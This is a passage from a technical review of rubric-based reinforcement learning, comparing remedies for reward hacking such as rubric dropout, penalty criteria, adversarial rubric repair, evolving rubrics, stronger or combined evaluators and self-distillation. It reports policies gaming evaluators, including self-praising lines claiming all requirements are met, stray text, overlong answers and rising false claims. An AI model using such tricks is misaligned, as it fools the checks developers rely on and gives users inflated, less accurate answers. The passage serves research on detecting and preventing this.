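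Dropout helped most on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the 8B science policy met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, versus 41.9% without dropout. In medicine, dropout raised the share of criteria met from 31.3% to 44.0% for those about considering the patient's context, but barely changed it for those about communication.

Dropping criteria did not always help. In medicine, the smallest policy did no better with 50% dropout, and the 8B policy with 60% dropout scored slightly below its result without dropout (27.7%). Perhaps too few criteria were left at each step to represent the whole rubric. Giving extra weight to criteria with varied marks scored lower still, at 27.0%.

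The medical gains may be due to chance. The 4B medical run with 50% dropout scored 26.2%, but a repeat with the same settings scored 23.1%, almost exactly the score without dropout. That difference is larger than any gain in the medical columns, and nearly every other setting had only one run. The science gains of 5 to 7 points are more convincing.

Dropout changes one line of the reward calculation, needs no extra evaluator calls, and lowered the full-rubric training reward by less than a point. But it can't help with text that sways the evaluator on every criterion at once. For example, a line claiming that the response meets all requirements earns credit whichever criteria remain. Dropout also sometimes removes the criterion that matters most, such as the one about aspirin. The researchers suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested this.

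### Dropping near-duplicates together

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same content. One medical rubric in the study has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, an elbow injury. Three of the criteria concern how the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of those requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If the software drops one of these three, the other two still reward the same content.

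If $r$ criteria always get the same mark, dropping each one independently with probability $f$ removes all of them with probability $f^r$, which is 12.5% for three criteria at 50% dropout. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and keeps or drops the whole block, so it removes all three with probability 50%. The researchers built the blocks before training by comparing the wording of the criteria.

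With half the criteria dropped, Block Dropout had a higher late reference score than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 in medicine. The 2.8-point lead comes from the later of two pairs of runs with the 4B medical policy. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind. Its average lead across both pairs is about 0.9 points, so the advantage is probably real but small.

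### Penalties for known tricks

If a developer knows what the trick looks like, adding a criterion that penalises it is a more direct remedy than dropout. After Llama 4 Maverick began telling the evaluator how good its responses were, *AdvancedIF* added criteria against this to every rubric. When it removed them, the policy went back to writing stray text and overlong responses that misled the evaluator. This was a qualitative check, without a count of how often it happened.

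An all-or-nothing reward gives a policy the most to gain from adding a line that sways the evaluator. Partial credit would weaken that incentive, but the policy trained with it averaged 53.6 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

A penalty discourages a trick only if it lowers the average reward by more than the trick raises it. Suppose a self-praising line adds three undeserved points half the time, for an average gain of 1.5. If the penalty is 2 points and the evaluator detects the line 60% of the time, the average loss is 1.2, so the trick still gains 0.3 points on average. Once every response in a group contains a self-praising line, they all get the same penalty and it cancels out of the advantages, just as a saturated criterion does, so the penalty is most useful while some responses still lack the trick.

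The larger limit is that nobody can list faults they haven't foreseen. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. No one writing the rubric would think to forbid that remark, and a general rule against irrelevance may be too vague to catch it.

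### Attacking the rubric before training

One way to find unforeseen faults is to have a model look for them before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system that does this in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
2. The evaluator marks the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
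3. A repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer model agrees that the revision catches the fault and preserves the other valid criteria.

In one example, the question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only for "Paris". An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a factual check. The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

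Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. Rubrics written directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong responses, reached 74.0%. The attacker had to write out a bad answer for repair to help much. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics stayed short, growing from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark.

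They then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers with a reference model's and corrects for length, Qwen2.5-3B won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training with the direct rubrics and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones. The gap was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-4B, which won 42.4% with the repaired rubrics and 41.7% with the direct ones.

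Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, and that seems right. With batches of 128 prompts and three passes through the data, each policy had only about 47 updates. In the dropout study, the reference score kept rising until about step 240. Step sizes differ between the two studies, but Yang and colleagues' runs may have ended before serious gaming would appear.

The repair takes many model calls, but a developer only has to run it once per rubric. The repaired rubric can still contain faults that the attacker didn't find or the quality judge didn't detect.

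### Adding criteria during training

A developer can instead add criteria during training, based on what the policy writes. In the method from Rezaei and colleagues, each step compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The model o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per prompt after duplicates are removed. GPT-4.1-mini then computes the reward using both the original and new criteria.

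The paper supports this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

Here $g_U$ is the policy update that a complete rubric would give, $g_R$ is the update from the actual rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover cases where o3-mini adds a bad one.

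With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8% over the original human-written rubrics.

*DR Tulu* uses a similar idea for its research agent. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a question and the material their searches found. It then writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric misses and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying source text word for word, which makes citations look precise. A set of criteria from an initial web search stays in place throughout. Among the newer criteria, the system deletes any that give every response the same score and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

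That rule keeps the rubric short, but it can remove a penalty once the penalty has worked. When no response copies its sources, every response gets the same score on the criterion against copying, so the rule drops it. The policy could then start copying again, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect the copying a second time.

DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this training. The starting point was the same agent after imitation learning, so the gain measures the effect of the whole reinforcement learning stage, and we can't tell from it how much came from changing the rubric. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours.

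### When rubric and policy change together

These two systems use a separate, fixed model to write criteria. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. The two share the same Qwen3 model, but each has its own small set of added weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer writes several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer against each rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

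The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts, which measure how far the rubric spreads the answers' scores apart, how much its criteria differ from one another, how closely it resembles a human-written rubric, and how much it helps the policy revise its answers to score higher on that human-written rubric. The last two parts hold the writer to an outside standard. Without them, the writer could earn reward for a rubric that separates answers on any feature.

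Ding and colleagues also tried a version that never uses the human-written rubrics. These are results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. The policies trained on HealthBench, so the other two columns test whether the improvement carries over:

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard | Other medical prompts | FollowBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After imitation learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
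| Fixed human-written rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Criteria from pairs of responses | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| Trained rubric writer, with human rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Trained rubric writer, without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The full method did best on all three tests. The version without human rubrics gained nearly as much on HealthBench-Hard, but on the other two tests it ended about 4 points below the imitation-trained policy it started from. The rubrics and the policy may have drifted together towards a narrow idea of a good medical answer. A narrow set of training prompts could explain the loss just as well, because training with fixed human-written rubrics did about as badly on those two tests.

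Ding and colleagues warn that training both parts from one model may amplify the parts' shared biases. Their experiments would have trouble detecting this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the training marks and judged the results. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

The fourth row shows a poor result for adding criteria from pairs of responses. It comes from a rival team's version of the method, which came close to the fixed rubrics with Qwen3-8B (37.7% against 38.3% on HealthBench-Hard). Still, the gains Rezaei and colleagues reported evidently depend on the setup.

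### Changing the evaluator

Better rubrics don't help if the evaluator applies them wrongly. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing a weak evaluator with a strong one greatly reduced undeserved credit. A stronger evaluator can also produce a better policy. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator instead of GPT-4o-mini. The policy's best rubric score, as graded by GPT-5.4, rose from 36.3% to 39.2% in science and by about one percentage point in medicine. But the stronger evaluator has to read every response, so the extra cost lasts for the whole run. In the dropout study, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

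Another option is to give credit only when several evaluators agree. If two evaluators each wrongly credit 20% of the criteria a response fails, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 4%. But evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If the second repeats 86.5% of the first one's errors, the rate Rao and Callison-Burch found for confident mistakes, both will be wrong on about 17%. Combining several small evaluators trained on the same teacher's labels would probably help little. Requiring agreement also denies credit more often to responses that deserve it.

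Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), cited in *Rubric Dropout*, found that combining ordinary reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on their panel's scores, so their results don't show whether a panel would be hard for a policy to game. If the panel were used for training, it could also no longer serve as an independent check on the policy.

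A cheaper option is to keep retraining a small evaluator on the policy's latest responses, as suggested earlier for a probe. With rubrics of 30 criteria, labeling each round of 500 responses with GPT-4o would cost about $10. The most useful examples would be those where the small evaluator gave credit and GPT-4o did not.

Retraining the evaluator should correct mistakes that the policy has already begun to exploit, but it would not find the next one in advance, and the evaluator would still inherit its teacher's blind spots. The supporting evidence is also indirect. Singh and colleagues retrained judges on newer models' answers, but those models had not been trained against the judges, so they were under no training pressure to fool them.

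### Training without an evaluator

The most drastic remedy is to train without an evaluator. Rezaei and colleagues train the policy to behave as if it had seen the rubric, because they found that a policy writes much better answers when it can see one. On medical prompts, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% from the prompt alone and 78% when it was also shown the rubric.

The policy writes one response from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the prompt, the rubric and the response. At each token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's by reducing

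$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the policy, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $T$ is its length, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. RuACT's teaching step works in much the same way, but it still needs an evaluator to choose the criteria and check the results. Here there are no marks at all, so the policy has no evaluator to fool. It also gets a separate signal for each token instead of one number for the whole response.

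The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on four policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's evaluator and GPT-5.4 to judge the results. Self-distillation produced average gains of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Results varied by policy. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 3.4 points from GRPO and nothing from self-distillation. The methods are best treated as equally good on this measure, but GRPO needed about a million evaluator calls for each medical run.

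They differed more in accuracy. A language model extracted the factual claims from the Qwen2.5-7B medical policy's answers and checked each one:

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share false | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% | 4.8 |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% | 9.1 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% | 17.3 |

GRPO more than tripled the number of false claims. The share of claims that were false also rose, so longer answers explain only part of the increase in this run. With self-distillation, the increase was roughly half as large, but answers still had nearly twice as many false claims as before. Removing the evaluator doesn't fix the rubric's bias toward covering more points, which a policy still learns when it imitates a rubric-following copy of itself.

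Self-distillation also can't teach behavior that the original model wouldn't show when given the rubric. It recovered only about 20% of the improvement from seeing the rubric in medicine and 11% in science. In science, GRPO with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B scored 39.2%, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation. Self-distillation is therefore most attractive when the only affordable evaluator is a poor one.

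### Which remedies have been tested with a small evaluator?

Most of the experiments that changed the rubric or the choice of criteria used a commercial or large evaluator:

| Study | Change | Evaluator in training | How the study judged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Random criteria left out | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6, throughout training |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric repaired before training | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1, after training |
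| Rezaei and colleagues | Criteria added from pairs | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro and public benchmarks |
| *DR Tulu* | Criteria added and pruned | GPT-4.1-mini | Public benchmarks |
| Ding and colleagues | Rubric writer trained with policy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Rubric writer updated when scores bunch | Qwen3-1.7B | Eight benchmarks, many with answer keys |

Only Chen and colleagues' RACE clearly used a small evaluator, since OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its "mini" models. Chen and colleagues didn't use a stronger judge to track the policy throughout training, so their benchmark gains don't show how much gaming the method prevented. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test with small evaluators so far, and adding a rubric didn't prevent reward hacking.

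Repaired rubrics look promising for small evaluators because they state the facts needed for each judgement. Yang and colleagues tried five other evaluators on the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, which they considered the weakest, had the largest relative gain on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, with accuracy rising from 63.4% to 71.5%.

Dropout, which leaves out some criteria at each step, would suit a small evaluator that marks one criterion at a time, such as the 1.7B-parameter probe. The probe could skip the omitted criteria, so 50% dropout would roughly halve its computation. In the published experiments, dropout saved no computation because GPT-4o-mini marked the whole rubric in a single call. But if the small probe behaves like the 8B probe, which ended up giving nearly full marks to everything, changing the set of criteria would make little difference to the reward.
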